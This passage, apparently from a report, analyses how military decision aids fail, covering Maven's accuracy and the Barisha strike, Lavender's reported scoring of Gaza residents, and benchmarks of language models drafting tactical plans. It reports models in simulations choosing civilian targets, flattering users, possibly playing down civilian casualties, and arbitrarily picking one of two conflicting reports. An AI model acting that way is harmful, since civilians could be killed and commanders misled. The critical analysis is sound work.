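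Pentagon data that appeared in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. On those figures, Maven made two and a half times as many errors as the analysts. No newer accuracy figure for its detectors appears to be public, and the 2024 data can't show how well they work now or how they performed in the Iran war. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the American drones she investigated, although some algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer.

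Low accuracy matters less if people examine each detection properly, but Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Barisha and Somalia

In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published a joint investigation into Maven's early use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most American surveillance was aimed at his compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

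The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press, according to the survivor, Barakat. He lost his right arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

At Barisha, the software correctly reported a vehicle, so this is not a case of a network mistaking the background for a target. The mistake was treating the people inside as enemies, and the published account doesn't say that Maven labelled them hostile. A more accurate vehicle detector would have produced the same alert. The case shows that a correct detection can lead to civilian deaths if a commander under pressure receives it without evidence of who is in the vehicle.

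The investigation makes a broader claim about Somalia. The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reports that deaths rose after Maven was introduced and finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair answer to advocates who say Maven saves lives, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase.

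American policy changed in the same year. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which gave commanders more freedom to strike, and his administration later loosened the general rules for strikes outside recognised war zones. In a hypothetical case where strikes then doubled from 20 a year to 40, while better detection cut civilian deaths per strike from 0.5 to 0.4, deaths would still rise from 10 to 16. We therefore can't tell from a rising total whether the software helped or harmed.

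The date Maven arrived is also a poor starting point for a comparison, because the operators in Somalia soon disconnected it. Manson writes that "it may as well have been in a closet". A better study would compare strikes that used Maven's detections with similar strikes that didn't, but Shabibi notes that the number of strikes its algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified.

An American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of its team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Kraus reports this claim but no test of it. Running Maven's detectors on the recorded video from the strike would show whether they could have found the civilians, though not whether the commander would have held fire.

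## Lavender in Gaza: rating people as targets from patterns in data

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scores individual residents of Gaza for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, whereas Maven's detectors look for people and vehicles in video. Lavender reportedly combines many kinds of surveillance data, including phone records and social contacts. It could pick up spurious patterns in that data, just as an image recogniser can learn to identify a tank by the grass around it.

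Most public information about Lavender comes from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts, as Wood and colleagues note. The main account is an investigation by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister Local Call. The AI Incident Database reproduces it as *‘Lavender’* (2024). The investigation relies on testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

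### Phones, contacts and a score from 1 to 100

According to +972's sources, Lavender uses mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost everyone from 1 to 100. Its developers fed it data on known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these operatives shared and looked for them in the rest of the population. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

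Nobody has published the list of characteristics. The best clue is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. It describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Sariel recommends combining photographs, phone data, contacts and social media connections. His examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

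In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this software was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Yoav said it had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. If he was right, the patterns helped identify real militants in at least some cases.

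### Known militants are not a random sample

Human Rights Watch infers from the lecture that the developers used positive-unlabeled learning, which starts with a list of known members and a much larger group of unlabeled people, some of whom are members not yet identified. The Lieber Institute at West Point instead describes Lavender as supervised learning, so outsiders disagree even about the basic method.

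If every member is equally likely to be on the list, developers can estimate how many people with a given pattern of behaviour are members:

P(member | pattern) = P(on the list | pattern) ÷ P(on the list | member)

Suppose an army knows 20% of all members, and 10% of the people with a certain pattern of calls are on its list of known members. The formula then gives a 50% chance that someone with the pattern is a member. But if the army has watched members with that pattern closely and already knows 80% of them, the true chance is 12.5%.

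Israel's list was probably uneven in this way. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. The army most wanted Lavender to find these junior operatives. More senior members were therefore probably overrepresented in the examples, and they may use their phones quite differently.

Some of the people used as examples of militants to train Lavender may not have been militants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants.

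If the label "operative" is applied too loosely in the training data, the model can rate civilians as targets. Rescue workers, for example, may take calls at all hours and travel to one bombed building after another. If the training data labels them as operatives, the model will learn to associate this behaviour with operatives, and may flag an ambulance driver who does the same. A test that used the same labels would count each flagged rescue worker as a success. To fix this, developers would have to correct the labels and retrain the model.

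### Traits that fighters share with their families

Even with correct labels, a trait can look like an excellent predictor in training and still pick out mostly the wrong people. In a hypothetical territory with 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 belong to an armed group. Each member has four adult relatives outside the group, none shared with another member. The members and these relatives all often call a known fighter, and nobody else does.

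Every known member in the training data has this trait, compared with about 12% of non-members. But 80% of the people who have it (120,000 of 150,000) are relatives, so the trait measures closeness to fighters rather than whether someone is one.

+972's sources said Lavender made similar errors, sometimes flagging police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns resembled those of operatives. They said it also flagged people who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. The name and phone errors come from confusing two people's records, and better records could prevent some of them.

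War also changes the behaviour that the model relies on. On 13 October 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. A change of address then said very little about whether somebody was a fighter. Phones became less informative too, because people lost them or gave them to friends and relatives. The invented territory can show how much a trait might lose:

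| Period | Members who often change phones | Others who often change phones | Share of changers who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 40% (12,000) | 2% (19,400) | 38% |
| During the war | 70% (21,000) | 60% (582,000) | 3.5% |

Before the war, someone who often changes phones is almost 13 times as likely to be a member as the average adult. During the war, the trait barely helps identify members, because the share of members among people who often change phones is close to the 3% among all adults. This shift is called concept drift. A model trained on pre-war data would still raise people's scores for changing phones. No public source shows how much weight Lavender gave to phone changes, or whether its developers adjusted for the drift.

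Changing phones causes a second problem, even if the score is right. A separate tool called Where's Daddy? reportedly used phone locations to alert officers when a marked person came home. B. said that if a target had given his phone to a son or an older brother, the army would bomb the relative's home instead. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function and warned that a phone's location doesn't reliably show where a particular person is.

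### The sample check and the 20-second review

Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool, according to +972's sources. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved Lavender's sweeping use. From then on, the sources said, officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had selected someone.

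Sampling was a reasonable way to test the software. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error was only about 3.4 percentage points either way. The standard the staff used to judge a rating correct matters more. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police officer could be "affiliated with Hamas" without belonging to its military wing. +972 treats the 10% counted as errors as the people who were not in the military wing, but if the staff accepted any affiliation with Hamas as correct, more than 10% were outside it.

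The sources said that, for junior operatives, the only human check on identity before a strike was to make sure the target was male, because the armed groups' military wings have no women. This check could not catch a man whom Lavender had flagged by mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work, and the military insists that analysts must examine each target independently.

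The sources also give reasons for relying on the software. One said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts some mistakes. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B.'s reason could be a good one if the software made fewer mistakes than grieving soldiers, but the investigation gives no error rate for people doing the same job.

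At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people, according to B. Reviewing each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours of work in total. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take 9,250 hours, or about 12 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. A more serious review would therefore have slowed the bombing, but it would have been possible.

### How many of the flagged people are wrong

Suppose a system in the invented territory finds 90% of the 30,000 members and wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000 adults. It flags 27,000 members and 9,700 other people:

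Share wrongly flagged = 9,700 ÷ (27,000 + 9,700) = 26%

Non-members outnumber members by more than 32 to one, so false alarms pile up as they did on the invented airfield battery's screen. Someone could describe this system as "90% accurate" because it finds 90% of members, even though more than a quarter of the people it flags are not members. The same phrase can describe very different systems:

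| What "90% accurate" means | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the people flagged are members | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| It finds 90% of members and clears 99% of others | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| It finds 90% of members and clears 90% of others | 27,000 | 97,000 | 78% |

Lavender's reported check sampled people the software had already selected, so its 90% is the share of selected people who were correctly marked. If the check was sound and the rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. The invented 26% is not an estimate of Lavender's error rate.

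But the rate probably did not hold, because the threshold moved. B. said officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and on days when they ran out, they attacked at a lower threshold. At times the definition of an operative was broad enough that the software brought up police officers and civil defence workers. A lower threshold adds the people about whom the model is least sure, as three invented settings show:

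| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share wrong overall | Share wrong among people newly added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18,000 | 1,940 | 10% | Not applicable |
| Medium | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% | 46% |
| Low | 29,100 | 29,100 | 50% | 90% |

A random sample taken at the high threshold would show that about 90% of the flagged people were members. Staff could keep quoting that figure after the threshold dropped to the lowest setting, where nine in ten of the newly added names are wrong, so they would need a fresh sample after each change. The male-only check would help somewhat. If a quarter of the people wrongly flagged at the medium threshold were women, removing them would reduce the error rate from 26% to 21%.

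### The Israeli military's account

In the fullest official reply, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says a person's inclusion cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. Under the procedure it describes, a trained analyst has to identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing the expected civilian harm.

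Some of this is compatible with what +972's sources said, because an army can require an independent examination while some of its officers spend 20 seconds on it. The IDF also denies that AI selects targets autonomously, but this doesn't address the narrower complaint that people formally approved each target while hardly checking it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

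The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's earlier description of software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that staff set. Both statements could be true if the army had stopped using that software, or if it doesn't regard a similarity score as a prediction. Yoav also stressed, in line with the official account, that people make the final decisions.

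### The film *NAZA* and a list of 47,653 names

The documentary *NAZA*, by Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, the journalist behind the Lavender reporting, presented new claims in September 2026. Its title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) reports that the film contains interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers and intelligence personnel, and that outlets including +972 had already published much of its material.

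The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* reports that an interviewee in the film says Lavender judged people by their phone behaviour, with a 15% margin of error, and attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. At 15%, between 9,000 and 10,500 of those attributions would be wrong. Screen Daily reports the 15% as an error rate considered acceptable, which would make it a limit rather than a measurement.

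+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that an Israeli military intelligence database lists 47,653 people as active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. If that list were complete and each flagged phone number belonged to a different person, at least 21% to 32% of the numbers would have been flagged wrongly. But a fighter may have several phones, and the list may be incomplete. +972's sources said the list was based on captured documents, which the magazine could not verify.

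The Times of Israel criticises the film for giving little information about the speakers' roles and no independent verification. Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’* reports a related objection from the military, that the interviewees mostly saw the early intelligence stages, not how others planned and approved strikes. This is a good reason to doubt what they say about final approval, but a weaker reason to doubt their description of Lavender, which belongs to the early stages.

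Academic work has not yet independently confirmed the reporting on Lavender. In the 2026 interview "Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system", the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak say the army lowered Lavender's threshold when it had aircraft available but no targets left, but their paper on the system relies on investigative journalism, including Abraham's. Woodcock also cites a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 targets detected in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025. The interview doesn't establish that Lavender produced them.

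Abraham told Screen Daily that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army killed civilians knowingly. Two sources had told +972 that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked. The IDF denies that its directives ever automatically approved a fixed number of civilian deaths. If the sources are right, even a perfect classifier would have led to many civilian deaths, because the army struck the operatives at home with their families.

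### Records that outsiders have not seen

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used its digital tools, or to what extent it combined them with other intelligence. The features, training labels and sample check results are unpublished.

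Casualty figures can't show how many people died because Lavender scored someone wrongly. Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, part of the period when +972's sources say the army relied most on Lavender. That total includes people killed beside an intended target and people killed in strikes that had nothing to do with the software. To count the deaths caused by wrong scores, investigators would need to know which strikes began with a score and who the marked people were.

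The army may have records that would settle much of the dispute. A log of the daily threshold would show whether officers lowered it after the sample check. The time between opening and approving each file would indicate whether 20 seconds was B.'s own habit or the normal length of a review.

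## Language models giving tactical advice on missing or contradictory reports

Lavender reportedly gives each person a score, whereas a language model, a program trained to continue text, can give an officer finished prose with a target, a reason for striking it and a timetable. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes early demonstrations of tools meant to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Probasco and colleagues worry that operators will use such a tool for tasks it hasn't been tested on, partly because its conversational manner makes it seem like a companion.

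### From intelligence reports to a strike plan

Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a targeting team that uses such an aid. When the analysts ask for targets, the aid analyzes intercepted conversations, satellite images of concealed vehicles and civilians' social media posts, then returns a ranked list with sources, confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target, and the aid drafts courses of action that pair aircraft with munitions. New intelligence then suggests the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for a plan that uses only aircraft already on station. The aid supplies one, with a note that the available munition has a larger blast radius.

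In a sequence like this, the model may build each answer on its earlier ones. If its first summary omits a report of a family in the building, its estimate of civilian harm may omit the family too. An officer who reads only the final plan will not know about the report.

All three kinds of failure can occur here. A language model's base algorithm includes its training objective, which at first is to predict the next word of existing text:

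P(text) = ∏ₜ P(wordₜ | all earlier words)

Training adjusts the model to make this probability high for a huge collection of documents. Later training rewards answers that people or automated checks rate highly. Neither stage requires a plan to obey an explicit tactical model, such as a map with distances or a running count of ammunition. The model may learn a good deal about distances and ammunition from text, but it can still write a convincing plan that sends one tank to two places at once. Better battlefield intelligence would not correct that error.

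One remedy is to add the missing constraints. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that puts a language model inside a structured planning process, so that its plans explicitly satisfy limits on space, resources and coordination. Distances and fuel are fairly easy to check, but enemy behaviour is much harder. Probasco and colleagues point out that few tactical models not based on physics have been adequately validated.

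A language model's knowledge also goes stale, because it stops at the end of training. Operators can supply current documents, which Breaking Defense calls a well-attested way to reduce invented answers. But a new document may contradict what the model learned in training, or an older document in the same folder, and the model must then give priority to the right one.

Language models can pick up on spurious patterns as simple as the way an officer words a question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list flattery among the failures researchers have seen in experiments, and warn that an aid might play down civilian casualties when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They also describe how an aid trained to give advice that fits existing doctrine could do well in every exercise but badly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

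### WARBENCH: 136 scenarios from real wars

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is the most detailed public test of language models on degraded tactical information. This team is different from the Li group that studied radar images. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, using conflict databases and case records of the International Committee of the Red Cross, and replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with generic ones. For the largest wars, they used a single engagement. Each model received a written description of the situation and had to draft its own plan.

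The team tested nine models in January and February 2026. Three were closed commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. A plan could earn up to three points for choice of targets, three for allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Three language models marked each plan against checklists, and the team averaged the marks and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

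With complete information, Claude had the highest average score, 0.84, and Llama-3.2-3B had the lowest, 0.17. Every model did worse when the two sides were unevenly matched. Claude scored 0.95 when they were of similar strength but 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.88 to 0.60. All the models also did worse on insurgencies than on wars between states. Li and colleagues suggest that the training texts mostly describe conventional wars, which would make this a distribution shift.

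They then removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences from each scenario. In a separate test, they replaced the same shares of the tactical details with conflicting reports from seemingly credible sources. Claude's score barely changed when 20% of the sentences were missing, but it fell to 0.74 at 40% and 0.52 at 60%. Contradictions lowered scores more than missing sentences did. With 40% of the details contradicted, Claude scored 0.48 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.06.

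Li and colleagues read the plans the models wrote when more than 40% of the text was missing. The models did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification, and they often fell back on whatever simple measure was left. If the terrain and civilian positions were hidden but the troop numbers were visible, a model would frequently just compare the numbers. When reports contradicted each other, the models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other.

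Suppose two equally credible reports put a village garrison at 40 soldiers and at 200. In an immediate assault, the attackers would suffer 5 casualties against 40 defenders and 60 against 200. If they waited for a drone to look first, they would suffer 10 in either case. An immediate assault would therefore average 32.5 casualties, so waiting is much better. A language model that adopts the report of 40 will forecast 5 casualties and recommend the assault, and its plan may not mention the other report.

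### A perfect reader would also lose points

Li and colleagues call the decline a collapse and conclude that the models cannot degrade gracefully. The scores alone don't establish this, because anyone who loses half the facts will plan worse. Suppose each fact appears in two sentences of a scenario, and the team removes sentences at random. A fact is lost only if both its sentences are, so removing 40% of the sentences removes 0.4², or 16%, of the facts. If the score depended only on the share of facts left, a reader who used every remaining fact perfectly would score 16% lower.

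| Sentences removed | Claude's score | Claude's loss | Perfect reader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 0.74 | 12% | 16% |
| 60% | 0.52 | 38% | 36% |

The close match is partly luck, since the figure of two sentences per fact is an assumption. But the table shows that an accelerating decline can come from the text rather than from weak reasoning by the model. The steeper decline with contradictory reports has a similar explanation, because a false fact misleads a planner while a missing one only leaves a gap. The benchmark does not compare the model with officers planning from the same damaged scenarios, so the team could not separate the model's share of the loss.

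The reading of the plans is therefore better evidence of a fault than the scores. It is also less precise, because Li and colleagues don't report how many plans relied on troop numbers or ignored a contradiction. They warn of "confidently flawed recommendations" but did not measure calibration.

The marking may also penalise the caution that they found missing, because the published rubric gives no points for admitting uncertainty or asking for another report. A plan to wait for the drone could score well on protecting troops and still lose most of the six points for targets and forces.

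The three models that marked the plans (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also among the nine being tested. Favouring their own plans could distort the ranking, but it would not easily explain why one model's score falls as its information gets worse. Li and colleagues compared several models' judgements with those of human experts on 27 scenarios and found 89% agreement on average, but they compared judgements of whether a plan broke the law, not whether it was tactically sound. The experts who designed the checklists specialised in military law.

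### A grounded helicopter attack and 125 sniper pairs

One published scenario resembles the 2008 battle of N'Djamena in Chad. About 400 government infantry with four tanks are defending the presidential palace against about 1,500 rebels, who are using a six-storey building to cut the road to the airport. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people is behind that building, across a shared courtyard. A dust storm has cut visibility to less than 1.5 kilometres.

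DeepSeek-V3.2 received all this information and wrote a fluent plan with a code name, three phases and a section on the laws of war. Government troops would broadcast a fake order on the rebels' radio frequency, warning of a helicopter attack to get the rebels to pull their heavy weapons off the roof. The tanks and infantry would then break through to the airport.

According to the plan itself, the storm has grounded the helicopters, and Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know helicopters could not carry out such an attack in that weather. The plan also assigns 250 ordinary infantry to 125 sniper-observer pairs and has them shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, which could cause an explosion beside the hospital.

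The plan also leaves nobody to hold the palace. It sends out all four tanks, with 150 soldiers behind them and the other 250 in buildings along the road, which accounts for all 400 infantry. Software that only added up the troops could have flagged this. A hurried officer might miss it, because the plan justifies each assignment separately. This example was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

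The same scenario shows why a comparison of troop numbers is a poor substitute for the missing facts. The ratio of almost four to one is, on its own, a reason to withdraw, but it leaves out the government's tanks, the rebels' three competing commanders and the hospital.

The models' refusals may depend on another surface cue. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18% of the scenarios and Claude 8%. All three closed models refused those linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although Li and colleagues considered the violence comparable. Since the scenarios named no countries, the closed models must have responded to other details. If they recognised the war, they may also have remembered how it went, and their scores on other famous battles would then overstate how well they reason. The team discarded scenarios that a model could recite, but could run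 its more sensitive memory test only on the open models.

A unit that loses its data link would have to rely on a model small enough to carry, and models that small did worst. Compressing them to run faster made their plans even worse. Phi-3 Mini's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12. The compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds on average to produce a plan, more than the benchmark's five-second limit.

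Asking models to reason in writing before answering helped slightly, raising decision quality by an average of 0.02 across the five models that could do it and compliance with the laws of war by 3.8 percentage points. The team reports these gains for the complete scenarios, so it is unclear whether reasoning would also help a model notice that two reports conflict.

### Civilian targets in 90 simulated crises

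In an earlier benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined which targets language models choose when nothing is hidden. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts in October 2025 or earlier, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn. The 30 available actions included strikes on five military targets, five civilian targets (such as a hospital or refugee camp) and five dual-use targets (such as a railway station).

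| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The menu described each target correctly, so stale data or mistaken identity cannot explain the strikes on civilians. The fault lies in the method, meaning the model's objectives or instructions. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a dual-use or civilian target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall bases these figures on a few historical attacks and intends them only for comparing models.

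Each simulation involved 252 choices (six countries taking three actions over 14 turns), and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 1.5% of the time. Picking at random from the menu would have produced 42 such strikes per simulation, or about 17% of choices. Random choice is a very low standard for an adviser on the use of force, but Drinkall tested no human players for a better comparison. He also acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, because half its options were strikes.

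The models played whole countries, with no uncertainty about the facts, so the figures are weak evidence of how an aid would advise a battery commander. But they show that the choice of model matters. Gemini-2.5 made about a quarter as many civilian strikes as LLaMA-3.1, a difference too large to be explained by chance, though GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either.

### Complete briefings and live systems

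In the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment, evaluators accepted the best tool's plans about twice as often as those of serving personnel. The tool worked from a complete briefing, so this result doesn't contradict WARBENCH. It is unclear from either published account whether the tool was a language model. Henley reports that the organisers remain wary of language models that may not have been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

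In a later sprint, researchers measured the crews' workload. Elizabeth Frost, who led the work for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free an operator's attention, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Crews could use that attention to check a plan against the original reports. No public experiment seems to have given officers and language models the same contradictory reports and compared their plans.

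Developers have since replaced all the models tested in both benchmarks, and newer ones may do better. The WARBENCH results give some reason for optimism, because the much weaker Llama-3.2-3B kept 35% of its original score when 40% of the details were contradicted, while Claude kept 57%. But no published results appear to show how later models handle the same damaged scenarios.

Live systems also do more than answer a single written question. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) are meant to scan intelligence systems continuously and offer commanders options. An agent could look for a missing fact, which the models in WARBENCH could not do. It could also choose a bad source and carry the error forward in its memory. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military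 Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that results from such tests do not justify broad claims about how an agent will behave in service. One reason is that an agent with a memory changes from week to week even if nobody updates it. This limit applies to both good and bad test results.

The documentation on deployed systems mostly shows that armed forces have bought them and what they are for. Drinkall lists American contracts that include Thunderforge, a 2025 project to draft operational plans and wargame them automatically, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model adapted to generate courses of action. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose frontier models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight. News reports describe Claude's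 use within Maven during the Iran war. No public investigation appears to have traced a wrong tactical decision to a language model's handling of missing or contradictory reports.

That absence is weak evidence of safety. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and lacks the capacity to test these models independently at the scale it needs. They fear that operators will defer too readily to articulate advice with precise coordinates.

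Pentagon policy also calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A new model's knowledge is usually more current because it has learned from more recent text, but 30 days leaves little time to test how it handles missing or contradictory reports. Each WARBENCH scenario took three to five hours to verify and annotate, or 408 to 680 hours for the whole set. Once such a set exists, though, testers can run it on every new model well within the 30 days.

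## How the failures differ, and which checks catch them

Thirty days of testing may be long enough to find some faults in a decision aid but far too short to find others. The table compares the eight cases and gives each of the three air defence incidents its own row because their causes differed.

| Case | Failure | How the aid was built | Error | Consequence | Last chance for a person to catch it |
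|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer and drone swarm (hypothetical) | Spurious pattern, exposed by concept drift | Learned | Missed threat | Successful attack on the ship | The crew's own look at the approaching swarm |
| Patriot, Dhahran, 1991 | Faulty rule | Handwritten rules | Missed threat | 28 soldiers killed | A restart in the 20 hours before the attack |
| Patriot, Kuwait, 2003 | Faulty rule | Handwritten rules | False alarm | Two aircrew killed | The crew's minute before firing |
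| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Unreliable identity data; no proven rule fault | Mainly handwritten rules | False alarm | One jet lost, crew survived | The captain's decision to fire |
| Closest-first laser rule (simulation) | Faulty rule | Handwritten rule | Poor choice of target | Ship lost in 34% of runs, against 11% under a better rule | Designers' comparison of rules |
| Minab, 2026 | Stale record | Record kept by people, fed into Maven | School listed as a naval facility | More than 150 people killed | Final review of the target |
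| Disguised vehicles in Ukraine | Stale training data | Learned | Mostly missed threats | No public measurement | The operator watching the video |
| Radar image benchmark (MSTAR) | Spurious pattern | Learned | Labels based partly on the ground | Inflated test scores | Researchers' checks on the benchmark |
| Lavender (as reported) | Spurious patterns and loose labels | Learned | Civilians rated as fighters | Unknown number of deaths | The officer's review before a strike |
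| Language models (WARBENCH) | Method that copes badly with conflicting reports | Learned | Plans based on one report of two | Lower scores, no known combat loss | An officer's comparison of the plan with the reports |

The people with the last chance to catch an error were often poorly placed to do so. The crew in Kuwait had about a minute to act, and nobody had told the crew at Dhahran how often to restart the system. Someone could usually have caught the error earlier and more easily. Programmers could have narrowed Patriot's criteria before the 2003 war, and an analyst did notice the changes at Minab in 2019.

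### How each kind of error repeats

A faulty rule produces the same mistake every time the same conditions occur. Any Patriot battery that ran the old software for 100 hours would have miscounted the time by a third of a second, whether in Saudi Arabia or in a laboratory. Engineers can therefore reproduce the error once they know which conditions to set. But a one-hour test would have shown a shift of only 7 metres, too small to cause concern.

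A stale record affects one site at a time, so a planner can't infer from a correct entry for a nearby barracks that the school's entry is also correct. Checking a random sample can estimate how many entries are wrong, but it leaves most of the wrong ones unidentified. In the invented file of 1,000 seven-year-old entries, 68 were wrong. An auditor who checks 30 at random will find about two of these on average and has a 12% chance of finding none. After a typical audit, about 66 wrong entries remain unidentified.

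A spurious pattern can pass any number of tests drawn from the same collection as the training data. The terrain rule for tanks and trucks scores 95% whether it is tested on a thousand such pictures or a million. A larger test measures that score more precisely but doesn't reveal that it is misleading.

### Testing the rules

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether software meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification suits the job. Verification could have caught Patriot's clock error, because the software was supposed to keep accurate time. The broad missile criteria might have passed verification, since the software may have matched contacts as its designers intended. Testers needed to run the criteria on the kinds of aircraft Patriot would encounter in Kuwait to find that fault.

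Testing the Patriot's software on randomly selected flights would have been inefficient. Patriot batteries shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties. Testers need about three times as many flights, or 60,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that rare (the "rule of three"). Wrong labels that didn't lead to a shot may have been more common, so fewer flights might have been enough. A systematic search is still much faster. Twenty speeds, 20 altitudes and 20 angles of descent make 8,000 combinations, which a simulator could run quickly. Testers would then check whether friendly jets ever fly in any of the combinations that the software labels as a missile.

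Long-run tests find errors that build up, but they have to last longer than any crew will run the system, which at Dhahran meant more than 100 hours. Because Patriot's error depended on the clock, testers could also have set the clock to 3.6 million ticks and seen the full shift at once. But they would have had to suspect the clock first, whereas a long test in real time can reveal slow faults nobody has thought of.

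Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify a learned model before deployment, using data its developers kept out of training. Johnson also recommends independent evaluation by several organisations at several sites. Outsiders are less likely to share the designers' assumptions, such as that a battery moves every few hours. But a sound rule can pass all these tests and later receive out-of-date data.

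### Keeping records current

If each record carries a date, software can remove an expired entry from the list of available targets until someone rechecks it. This is stricter than the alerts that commanders reportedly set aside before the Minab strike, because the entry stays off the list if nobody acts.

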